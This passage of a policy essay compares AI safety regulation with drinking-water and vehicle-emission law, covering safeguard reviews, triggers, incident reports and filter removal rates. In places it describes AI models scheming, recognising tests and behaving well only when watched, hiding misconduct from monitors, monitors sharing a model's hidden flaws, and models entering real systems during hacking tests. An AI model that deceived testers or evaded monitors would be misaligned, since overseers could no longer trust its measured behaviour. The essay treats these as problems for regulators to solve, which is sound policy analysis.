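More capable AI could speed up that invention. Anthropic already uses automated monitoring to look for misbehaviour by the models its staff use, and its August report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's misalignment assessment. Capable models can also find flaws in software before criminals do, which was the purpose of giving Mythos Preview to selected partners first. This work reduces H rather than f, because an attack does less harm when its target is better defended.

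However, R falls only if AI speeds up protection more than it speeds up the danger. If AI doubles the speed of both capability and safeguard research, H doubles every six months, f halves every year, and R quadruples in two years instead of four. Developers have strong commercial reasons to use their models for capability research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms of Anthropic that includes the claim that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.

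AI monitors also bring a new risk, because a carbon filter has no connection with the benzene it traps, but a company may use one copy of a model to watch another. If training has given both copies the same hidden flaw, the monitor could miss the behaviour it is supposed to catch. An agency that listed AI monitoring as a safeguard would need evidence that the monitor still works when the model it watches fails.

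### Forecasts and the timing of reviews

The list of safeguards stays the same between reviews while models improve. If H doubled every year, R would double between yearly reviews, and would grow 64-fold over the six years that water law allows between reviews. If the agency reviewed the list yearly but took another year to turn its evidence into a rule, the safeguards it chose for today's models would stay in force until the danger was four times as great.

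An agency could try to allow for growing capability by choosing safeguards for the models it expects. Past forecasts suggest that it would often underestimate those models and choose safeguards that are too weak. Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

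Todd's own forecast shows how this could upset a regulator's timetable. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. An agency that had scheduled safeguards for 2030 based on that forecast would have needed them more than three years earlier. Forecasts about original mathematics were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

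Forecasters have sometimes done better. When the research organisation Epoch AI checked predictions for 2025, the median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath and fairly close on two other tests. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. That is worrying for a regulator trying to prevent catastrophes, but one test in one year is weak evidence that people underestimate dangerous abilities in particular.

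Todd found the leaders of AI companies only slightly too optimistic, which made them better guides than most outsiders. A regulator could therefore ask developers what they expect their next models to do. But developers might be less candid if bold predictions led to stricter rules.

More frequent reviews are worth having because they would shorten the delay before existing safeguards come into use. If the agency revised its list every quarter, H would grow by only about 19% between reviews. But the agency can't require safeguards that nobody has invented, so if f still halves only every two years, R rises by about 41% a year however often the agency meets.

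### Requiring technology that does not exist yet

Lawyers call a rule "technology-forcing" when it sets a target that current equipment cannot meet and gives companies a deadline for meeting it. The best-known example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, in which Congress told car manufacturers to cut the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in exhaust by 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year. They had until the 1976 model year to cut nitrogen oxides by 90% from 1971 levels. A manufacturer needed EPA's certificate to sell a car, and faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car it sold without one.

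Congress let EPA postpone each deadline by one year if manufacturers showed the technology was not available. Manufacturers asked for the extra year in 1972, and EPA Administrator William Ruckelshaus refused. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent the decision back to EPA. It reasoned that wrongly refusing a delay could do serious economic damage, while wrongly granting one would add relatively little pollution. Ruckelshaus then granted the year, but set interim limits strict enough that most manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to their 1975 cars.

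After more delays, the hydrocarbon target took effect with the 1980 model year and the carbon monoxide target, with some waivers, a year later. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide target in 1977, and a national limit as strict as the original did not take effect until the 1994 models.

The law still succeeded by the test of R = H × f. Americans drove about twice as many miles in 1990 as in 1970, so without controls, pollution would have roughly doubled. With a 90% cut per mile, total pollution falls to a fifth of its original level (2 × 0.1 = 0.2) once clean cars have replaced dirty ones. The target was ambitious and driving grew slowly, so growth did not defeat the standard.

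If H doubled every year, the growth would cancel a 90% cut in about three years and four months. A five-year delay, like the one for hydrocarbons, would multiply the danger by 32. The court's reasoning in 1973 also depended on a year's delay doing little harm, which a court could not assume about frontier AI. An AI statute that allowed extensions should therefore require the developer to show both that the technology is not ready and that waiting would be safe.

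Congress also had two advantages when it set car emission limits in 1970. It could express the target in grams of pollutant per mile, and engineers already knew that catalysts could clean exhaust, though not whether they would last for years of driving. An AI law could set a comparable target for misuse filters, such as a maximum success rate for independent attackers by 2029. For loss of control, nobody has an equally clear target or a prototype of a safeguard that would meet one.

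The penalty for missing the deadline may be more credible for AI than it was for cars. Stopping the sale of new cars would have put hundreds of thousands of people out of work, which made a postponement almost inevitable. An AI developer that misses a safety deadline can keep selling its existing model while it holds back the new one. The specimen clause covers only safeguards that already work in deployed systems, so a drafter would have to add future targets to it.

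### Triggers and limits on pace

The law could set a capability threshold and require extra safeguards as soon as a model reached it, without waiting for a review. ARI's blueprint would give the government early notice of advances in one capability, the automation of AI research. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated this research, and would report any material change within four business days. ARI considers this capability the most likely to make development outpace a fixed review cycle.

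Anthropic's experience shows how a trigger can go wrong. METR found it plausible that models had crossed a threshold that Anthropic thought they had not. Between its first and second risk reports, Anthropic also revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. It may have had good reasons, but a company that can revise its own triggers can also postpone its obligations. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have also saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

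Outside reviewers might not settle the matter either. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence would still need a rule for deciding doubtful cases. An addition to the specimen clause might read:

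> (f) The Agency shall list the safeguards required for each critical capability. A developer shall apply them to a model with that capability before any further use of the model, inside or outside the company. If testing cannot show that a model lacks the capability, the developer shall treat the model as having it.

The last sentence would make saturated tests a problem for the developer instead of the public. It would also subject many models to the strictest rules only because nobody had built a hard enough test, so the agency would have to keep producing harder tests. Paragraph (f) still allows R to rise if the listed safeguards are too weak for the capability. To prevent that, the agency would need the power to hold a model back, as it would have under a risk ceiling.

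Limits on the pace of development act on H directly. In the invented case, R would stay level if H grew by no more than 41% a year instead of doubling. The SAFE AI draft would let CAISI set such limits on capabilities or on the inputs to development. Inputs such as computing power are easier to measure, but ARI points out that more efficient algorithms may let models trained with less computation match today's most advanced models. A fixed cap on computation would therefore slow the growth of H at first but gradually lose its effect.

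Besides delaying benefits, a pause in capability might slow the improvement in f, because researchers can test some safeguards only on models capable enough to defeat them. A limit on pace would work best if it allowed developers to build a stronger model for safety testing under tight security before anyone could use it commercially.

Companies would also have to trust that their competitors were observing the limit. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He called this the key step in verifying any commitment on pace, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. A statute could address the second objection by making access compulsory.

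### When a rival releases a comparable model

Some companies' frameworks have allowed weaker safeguards in response to competition. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

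Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision. If another company passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its models would then add little to the total risk. In that case, it would also acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. According to the criticisms in Mowshowitz's article, the third version of the policy went further and dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and argued more generally that Anthropic can do far more to raise the industry's standards if it stays at the frontier.

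The argument for such a clause is strongest for misuse. Suppose attackers would cause $10 billion of harm without safeguards, and one company's filters let through 5% of that harm while a rival's let through 50%. If all the attackers use the rival's model, the expected harm is $5 billion whether or not the careful company weakens its filters to match. In practice, some attackers would not know which model was easier to misuse, and the rival might later improve its filters, so matching the rival would usually add some harm.

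The argument fails for loss of control, because the risks from separate models add up. If each company's model would cause $10 billion of expected harm without safeguards, and safeguards reduce this to $0.5 billion for the careful company and $5 billion for its rival, the total is $5.5 billion. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, the total rises to $10 billion. A framework that treats both dangers alike could excuse a large increase in risk because someone else was already reckless.

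These clauses can also set each other off, since each company's retreat gives its rivals a reason to follow. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell sensible changes from retreats when companies did not publish their reasons. California's law permits both kinds of change, as long as the developer publishes a justification.

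A duty that applied to every frontier developer would remove most of the excuse, because the agency could act against the reckless rival. But it could not act if the rival were abroad or had already published its model's weights, so the statute should say that a rival's release is never a defence for lacking a safeguard against loss of control. For misuse, the agency could have a narrow power to relax a filter after finding that the same dangerous help was freely available elsewhere and that nobody could withdraw it.

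## What could replace concentrations and dose-response data

Drinking water law uses measurements to set a goal, choose a limit and check compliance. EPA set the goal for benzene at zero because studies of exposed workers showed that it causes cancer. To choose the limit, EPA used figures for how well treatment could remove benzene, the lowest concentration laboratories could reliably measure and the cancer risk that would remain. Utilities use laboratory tests of their water to show that they meet the limit. An AI law would need other evidence for each of these purposes, though for some of them it could rely on less than EPA used for benzene.

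### How EPA turns a chemical into a risk estimate

By the early 1980s, US agencies were drawing very different risk estimates from the same studies of chemicals, and both companies and campaigners were suing them. In 1983 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a report known as the Red Book that divided risk assessment into four steps. The National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* describes the first step, hazard identification, as determining whether exposure to something can make a health condition more common. Dose-response assessment works out how the harm changes with the amount of exposure. Exposure assessment estimates how much people take in, and risk characterisation combines the results into an estimate of the harm to a population.

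EPA's *Chemical Assessment Summary* for benzene illustrates the steps. The hazard was clear because workers in shoemaking, oil refining and the chemical industry had developed leukaemia unusually often. EPA based the dose-response relation on a study of 1,165 men who had worked with rubber hydrochloride. Nine died of leukaemia, compared with 2.7 expected deaths. The researchers measured exposure in ppm-years, with one ppm-year equal to a year of work in air containing one part of benzene per million. Below 40 ppm-years there were 2 deaths compared with 1.83 expected, and at 200 or more there were 5 compared with 0.21 expected.

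For exposure, EPA assumes an adult who weighs 70 kilograms and drinks two litres of water a day for life. It estimates that each microgram of benzene per litre adds between 0.44 and 1.6 in a million to that person's lifetime risk of leukaemia. At the legal limit of 5 micrograms, the extra risk is therefore

5 × (0.44 to 1.6 in a million) = 2.2 to 8 in a million.

If a million people drank such water all their lives, it would give about two to eight of them leukaemia. The total would be somewhat higher, because this estimate excludes benzene that people absorb through their skin or breathe in after it evaporates from the water. EPA published the estimate in 2000, long after it set the limit, but its 1985 figure is only slightly above the top of the range.

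The multiplication works only if risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. Nobody has observed this at the doses found in drinking water. By EPA's conversion factors, drinking water at the limit for 70 years equals about 0.02 ppm-years of continuous breathing. That is thousands of times less than the exposure of the workers whose excess risk was clear, and EPA accepts that the study cannot show the risk even just below 200 ppm-years. If risk rose with the square of the dose instead, a dose 3,000 times smaller would carry a risk 9 million times smaller.

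Much of the precision in the benzene figure comes from an assumption EPA made where data were lacking. The analyst whose work EPA used calculated 96 estimates from different assumptions, and the highest was almost 300 times the lowest. Once EPA assumed a straight-line relationship between dose and response, the range shrank to a factor of about 3.5. EPA defends the straight line as a default because the true curve could bend either way at low doses.

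The Red Book also allowed an agency to stop after hazard identification and regulate, if policy or its statute called for that. EPA set its zero goal for benzene in roughly this way. It needed to know that benzene causes cancer and that nobody had found a safe dose, but not how many cancers a given amount would cause. A legislature could set a zero goal for AI catastrophes on similar grounds if it had good reason to think that frontier models could cause one.

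### What is missing for AI

Hazard identification is the easiest step to carry over to AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that policymakers should use evidence from modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons, as well as from harms that have already happened. They also say that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are, but that disagreement concerns the later steps. A model that can break into computer systems is a hazard even if nobody knows how often people will use it that way.

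A list of hazards is harder to keep complete for AI than for a chemical. Benzene has the same properties in every sample, whereas each new AI model can have abilities that earlier ones lacked. Pistillo gives the example of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI's December 2023 safety framework did not cover scheming, and testers then found signs of it in the company's later models.

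Dose-response assessment is hard to apply to AI because AI has no obvious unit of dose. Requests to a model are easy to count, but a billion requests for recipes may do less harm than one long conversation with a skilled terrorist. The computation used in training is also measurable, and laws use it to decide which models to cover, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do. A regulator could treat capability as the dose, but it would then need to know how much harm each increase in capability adds, and no study has established that.

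Researchers also have few or no AI catastrophes to count. Nine deaths were a weak basis for estimating the risk from benzene, but they were enough to show that risk rose with exposure. Researchers cannot fit a dose-response curve if no deaths have occurred at any dose.

Exposure to AI misuse is difficult to assess because people respond to safeguards. The amount of benzene in a town's water depends on its wells, nearby industry and treatment plant, and the chemical does not move to whichever plant has the weakest filter. But if a developer blocks one method of getting dangerous help, criminals can try another or switch to a competitor's model. A survey of how people misuse a model this year may therefore be a poor guide to next year, especially if it prompts the developer to change its filters.

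Testing an AI model can also change its behavior. In 2015 EPA announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to run their full emission controls only during official tests. Something similar can happen with a capable AI model without anyone programming it, because the model can sometimes detect from a task's content that it is being tested and may then behave differently.

Suppose a model breaks its developer's rules in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests as tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers will then measure a rate of 0.4% (2% × 0.2). If the next model behaves the same in real use but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.1%, and the developer could report a fourfold improvement. Testers can make their tasks more realistic and compare the results with samples of actual use, but they still need to find out how many tests the model recognised,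 which is hard if the model hides its recognition.

Without a dose-response relation or a reliable exposure figure, risk characterisation becomes a judgement in words, such as Anthropic's ratings of "very low" and "low". Such a judgement may be correct, but a regulator cannot use it in a calculation.

### Capability tests and trials with novices

Most developers' frameworks use capability thresholds as a stand-in for the missing risk numbers. This works best when two testers would agree on whether a model has reached a threshold. Pistillo reports criticism that many thresholds are too vague for such agreement, including OpenAI's reference to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Britain's government has recommended "specific, testable observations" instead.

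A capability evaluation gives stronger evidence when the model succeeds than when it fails. If a model breaks into a test network without outside help or cheating, it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. Even a perfect evaluation would cover only part of what the Red Book requires, because it is more like testing how toxic a chemical is than measuring how much of it people are drinking.

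A trial with novices comes closer to a dose-response study. Researchers recruit people without specialist training, give them a harmless task that resembles part of making a weapon, and randomly assign them to work with an AI model or with only ordinary sources such as the internet. The difference in performance between the groups is the model's "uplift". The trial tests whether people can follow the model's advice, notice its mistakes and do the physical work, which a test of the model alone can't show.

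The groups have to be large. Suppose 10 of 50 people finish the task with the model and 5 of 50 finish without it. The model appears to double the success rate, from 10% to 20%. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the results are compatible with no benefit or with more than tripling the success rate. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase from 10% to 20%.

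Recruiting 400 people and supervising them through weeks of laboratory work could take so long that the developer replaces the model first. A regulator might therefore run a large trial occasionally, use quick tests in between, and check whether the quick tests had predicted the trial's result. This would be better than relying on tests that nobody has compared with human performance.

The trial is also limited because it has to use a harmless task. Researchers could measure how infectious the waterborne parasite *Giardia* was by feeding it to volunteers, as a study from 1954 did, but nobody can ethically let volunteers finish making a weapon to see whether it works. The trial therefore covers only selected steps, and someone has to judge how much those steps matter to the whole attack. Testing novices can also miss some dangers, since a model that adds little to a beginner's chances might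 save an expert months of work.

### Risk models built on expert estimates

Risk modellers try to combine such results by breaking a route to catastrophe into stages and estimating each one. Water scientists do the same. *Inferences Drawn from a Risk Assessment Compared Directly with a Randomized Trial* contains a model of the risk from *Giardia*, and each quantity in it has a rough counterpart in a model of AI misuse. A log unit in the table is a factor of ten, so 3 log units of removal means treatment stops 99.9% of the parasites.

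| Quantity in the water model | Value used for *Giardia* | Rough counterpart for AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Parasites in the source water | 2.68 per litre on average | People trying to use a model for an attack |
| Share of parasites the laboratory method finds | 40% | Share of attempts that monitoring detects |
| Removal by settling and filtration | 3.84 log units | Attempts that filters stop |
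| Removal by chlorine | 3.5 log units | Attempts that other safeguards stop |
| Water each person drinks | 1.2 litres a day | Amount of help each attacker obtains |
| Chance that a single parasite infects someone | About 2% | Increase in the chance that an attack succeeds |
| Share of infected people who fall ill | 40% | Share of successful attacks that cause great harm |

Laboratory or field data can inform every figure in the middle column, but some figures are still very uncertain. The standard deviation for chlorine is 2.93 log units, a factor of about 850. For AI, trials could inform the second-to-last row and contests between attackers and filters could inform two other rows, but experts would have to supply most of the remaining numbers.

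Errors grow as modellers multiply such guesses. Suppose experts know each of four quantities to within a factor of ten in either direction. If their errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of roughly 100 in either direction (10 to the power of √4). If they make the same kind of mistake each time, such as underestimating how quickly models improve, the product could be wrong by a factor of 10,000. Such an uncertain estimate would be little help in judging whether a system meets a legal ceiling of 1 in 10,000.

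Such a model could still help a regulator decide what to do first. If experts disagree by a factor of 1,000 about how many people would attempt an attack, but only by a factor of three about how much an AI system would help them, another expensive trial of that help would reduce the total uncertainty very little. The regulator could also use the model to see which safeguard lowers the estimate most, even if the estimate itself is too high or too low.

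Water scientists can sometimes check their risk estimates against actual illness. In a study EPA described in 1994, 299 households drank water from a reverse-osmosis filter and 307 drank their ordinary tap water, which came from a poor source but was fully treated. The comparison linked 35% of reported stomach illness to the tap water. AI researchers can compare their risk models with minor incidents, but they have no equivalent check for catastrophes.

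### Incident reports

Incident reports provide evidence from real use. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting adverse events, partly because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. They add that existing regulators could address some of the problems these reports uncover. California, New York and Illinois have since required reports of certain safety incidents.

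In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems during hacking tests. Because of these incidents, a regulator no longer has to ask experts whether a model might go beyond a test and affect somebody else's system. But the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the incidents provide little evidence of how well those safeguards work for ordinary customers.

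To turn a count of reported incidents into a rate, a regulator would also need to know how many similar tests ended without incident and how many incidents nobody noticed. Suppose one developer detects half of its incidents and reports 10, while another detects a tenth and reports 4. The first has probably had 20 incidents and the second 40, although the second looks safer because it reported fewer. A law that penalised developers by the number of incidents they reported would reward poor monitoring.

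Water laboratories get round this problem by adding a known number of parasites to a clean sample and counting how many their method finds. A regulator could similarly plant harmless imitations of misconduct by a model in a developer's records without telling the developer's monitoring staff. If monitoring caught 40 of 100 imitations, four detected real incidents would suggest a true total of about ten. The estimate would be too low if real misconduct was harder to spot than the imitations, which is likely if a model is trying to hide it.

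Estimating catastrophic risk from incident reports also requires an estimate of the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe. If there are ten incidents a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000. The number of incidents can come from reports, but the 1 in 10,000 is again an expert's guess. Incident reports are therefore more useful for finding weak safeguards than for estimating catastrophic risk.

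### Parasites that utilities do not have to count

Water law also covers dangers that utilities cannot routinely measure, and supporters of an AI version can point to its rules on germs. In 1989 EPA set goals of zero for *Giardia*, viruses and the bacterium *Legionella* in water from rivers, lakes and similar sources. EPA believed that routine monitoring for these organisms was not economically or technologically feasible, so it required treatment techniques instead of setting numerical limits.

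Utilities had to remove or kill at least 99.9% of *Giardia* cysts (the tough form in which the parasite survives in water) and 99.99% of viruses, but they did not have to count the cysts or viruses before or after treatment. Under the current rule, in the eCFR's *Filtration and Disinfection*, a utility instead checks the cloudiness of its filtered water, since a filter that lets through a lot of fine particles may be letting through cysts too. The 1989 standard for ordinary filters allowed no more than 0.5 units of cloudiness in 95% of each month's measurements, and never more than 5.

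The stand-in for disinfection is the concentration of chlorine multiplied by the time it stays in contact with the water. A utility compares the result with a table of the values needed to kill the required share of organisms. Some utilities with very clean sources may skip filtration, but they must protect the surrounding land, undergo yearly inspections and have either backup disinfection equipment or an automatic shut-off. A utility that causes an outbreak can lose the right to skip filtration.

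These checks are imperfect. In a survey of 66 treatment plants, researchers found *Giardia* or another parasite, *Cryptosporidium*, in the treated water of 39%. Of the plants with parasites, 78% met EPA's cloudiness standards. Many of the parasites may have been dead, so a plant that failed to remove them all was not necessarily making people ill. EPA's *Giardia* (1999) cites one survey in which cloudier untreated water was more likely to contain high levels of *Giardia*, and two in which researchers found no relationship.

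### Whether infection data justified the percentages

One could object that EPA could do without routine measurements only because scientists already knew how infectious the organisms were. EPA aimed for less than one illness a year for every 10,000 people, and later calculations used infection data to convert such a target into the percentage of organisms that treatment must remove.

In the water model, the chance of infection from swallowing *d* cysts is 1 − e^(−0.0198*d*), or about 2% for one cyst and 18% for ten. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 allows a person to swallow only about one cyst every 200 years. At two litres a day, that is one cyst in 145,000 litres, far too few for a utility to check directly. If treatment removes 99.9% of cysts, the untreated water can contain one cyst in 145 litres, or about 0.7 per 100 litres. Rose, Haas and Regli (1991) reach the same figure in *Risk assessment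 and control of waterborne giardiasis*, and add that water with 70 cysts per 100 litres would need treatment that removes 99.999%.

But their article came out two years after the rule. EPA wrote in 1994 that its risk assessments had been highly uncertain when it made the rule, so it had chosen a simple and cautious requirement. It had assumed that the percentages would be enough for the vast majority of systems. The infection data were also sparse and inconsistent. In the 1954 study, ten cysts were enough to infect volunteers, but in a later experiment where everyone received the same dose, one strain infected all five volunteers and another infected none of five.

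EPA's assumption proved doubtful. At about 45% of the surveyed plants, the untreated water contained at least 100 cysts per 100 litres. With only 99.9% removal, the formula gives a yearly infection risk of about 1.4%, more than 100 times the target. The real risk was probably lower, because many of the cysts were dead and many plants removed more than the law required. EPA worried that those plants might disinfect less to meet new limits on disinfection by-products, since they could do so and still meet the removal requirement.

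EPA could therefore write the rule without a precise dose-response relation, but it needed measurements to find out that the rule might be too weak. In 1998 EPA added a zero goal for *Cryptosporidium*, required filtering systems to remove 99% of it and tightened the standards for cloudiness. A later rule, in the eCFR's *Bin classification for filtered systems*, groups plants after they monitor their untreated water, so that those with dirtier sources have to do more.

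### A removal rate for AI safeguards

An AI regulator could set a similar percentage for misuse filters. In Gray Swan's November contest, the best model let through 0.3% of attempts, which is about 2.5 log units of removal, and the weakest let through 11.4%, or about 0.9 log units. The regulator could require 3 log units, or 99.9%, against a standard set of attacks and let developers choose how to achieve it. The duty would then depend less on a compulsory list of safeguards.

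The required percentage reduction in risk would have to rise as models became more dangerous. The 1989 rule applied the same percentages however contaminated the source was, and a technology benchmark for AI would have the same weakness as capabilities grew. If expected harm without safeguards doubled every year, developers would have to halve the share that safeguards fail to prevent each year (another 0.3 log units of reduction) to keep the remaining risk constant. Capability tests could do what source-water monitoring does for drinking water by placing each model in a group with its own required percentage.

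Removal rates are less reliable against attackers than against parasites, because a person who finds a way past an AI safeguard can publish it for others to use. A safeguard that stopped 99.9% of attacks on Monday might stop hardly any by Friday if every attacker had switched to that method. The agency would have to update its test attacks constantly, keep some of them secret, and measure how quickly a developer closed a gap as well as how many attacks the safeguard stopped.

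Adding up the protection from separate safeguards is also risky. Three safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks will together stop 99.9% if they fail independently. But if 5% of attacks can defeat all three, perhaps because the request is in a code that none of them can decipher, the combination stops no more than 95%. EPA found a milder version of this problem with viruses. Its disinfection tables came from laboratory tests on separate virus particles, but in rivers viruses often cling to clumps of debris, which protect them from disinfection and can also slip through filters. An AI agency would therefore need to test the safeguards together.

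The operating checks would transfer more easily than the percentages. An agency could require a developer to confirm continuously that every request reaches its filters, that monitoring is switched on and that planted test requests set off an alarm. Such checks might have caught the gap in Anthropic's classifiers within days instead of eleven months. A further addition to the specimen clause might read:

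> (g) The Agency shall set, for each kind of misuse it lists, the share of test attacks that a developer's combined safeguards must stop, and renew the set of test attacks at least every three months. A developer shall continuously check that its safeguards are working and suspend access to a model while a required safeguard is not working.

Like the shut-off rule for chlorine, the last requirement would not depend on any estimate of risk. It would need exceptions for hospitals and other users who could be harmed if a model suddenly became unavailable. EPA's rule has a similar exception, which lets a state require backup equipment if an automatic shut-off would endanger health or interfere with firefighting.

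Paragraph (g) covers only misuse because testing safeguards against loss of control would mean imitating behaviour that may never have occurred. The agency could still require monitoring, restricted permissions and regular tests with planted misconduct. It should not present the test results as a percentage of the risk removed.

### Who chooses the assumptions

In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, the AI policy researcher Miranda Bogen argues that AI policy should learn from environmental health regulation because its measurements were often disputed. In the 1960s and 1970s, laboratories began detecting much smaller amounts of chemicals before scientists agreed on what those amounts did to people. A 1958 law, the Delaney Clause, had banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals at any dose. When regulators used it against artificial sweeteners,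 critics objected that the rats in the studies had received unrealistic amounts.

One lesson Bogen draws from the Red Book is to keep risk assessment separate from risk management, which is deciding what to do about the risk. If the same people do both, they may adjust the science to suit the policy, or present a policy choice as though science had settled it. Bogen sees the same danger when a developer tests its own model and declares it fit for release, because the choice of test may have determined the result.

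The assumptions behind an estimate can also change for political reasons. Radiation rules, like the benzene estimate, have long assumed that risk falls in a straight line with dose, all the way to zero. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider that assumption, and according to Bogen the order cited no supporting evidence. Bogen also reports that EPA's deputy administrator has told staff to stop using the programme that produced the benzene estimate. An AI agency's assumptions about untested capabilities or undetected incidents would be just as open to political change. A statute could set the most important ones in law, as paragraph (f) does by treating a model as dangerous if tests cannot show otherwise.

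Bogen's comparison fits everyday harms better than catastrophes. A hiring system that ranks some applicants slightly too low affects thousands of people, so researchers can compare groups and look for a pattern, much as they did with benzene workers. They cannot do that for a disaster that has not happened. Bogen also accepts that the comparison has limits, since the number of chemicals is fairly finite, while small changes to an AI model can alter its safety. The advice to separate testing from decisions applies to both kinds of harm, and following it would take few resources. One office could publish how many attacks succeeded and how uncertain that figure was, and another could decide whether the result was acceptable.

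In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the law professor Margot Kaminski is more doubtful about the whole approach. Risk regulation works best on problems that people can quantify, and Kaminski warns that it can lead regulators to overlook other harms. A source Kaminski draws on reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to consider terrorist attacks, saying that nobody could quantify the risk. An AI agency could make a similar mistake by focusing on misuse filters, which are easy to test, and neglecting loss of control.

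Kaminski also points out that risk regulators usually try to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom ask whether people should use it at all. A best-available-safeguard duty fits this description, since it assumes that developers will release their models once the safeguards are in place. Kaminski's examples of hard-to-quantify harms include discrimination and threats to privacy, but the article also discusses complex systems, which have many tiny failures and a few enormous ones. In such systems, a long list of small incidents may reveal little about how large the worst one could be.

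The objection about numbers is weaker against this duty than against a risk ceiling or a cost-benefit test, because the agency can require a safeguard without estimating the probability of catastrophe. But choosing 99.9% instead of 99.99% would still mean deciding how much danger to accept, even if the choice looked technical. Kaminski borrows Wendy Wagner's phrase "science charade" for policy choices that experts present as scientific findings. EPA was fairly open about making a policy choice in 1994, when it described its percentages as a cautious choice under uncertainty.

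An AI statute could require the same openness. With each list of safeguards, the agency would have to publish the dangers it has no usable way to measure and the precautions it has chosen instead. For the most serious of these dangers, the agency might, as a precaution, withhold permission until the developer has made a convincing case for safety. Kaminski notes that the United States already regulates new medicines and nuclear reactors this way.
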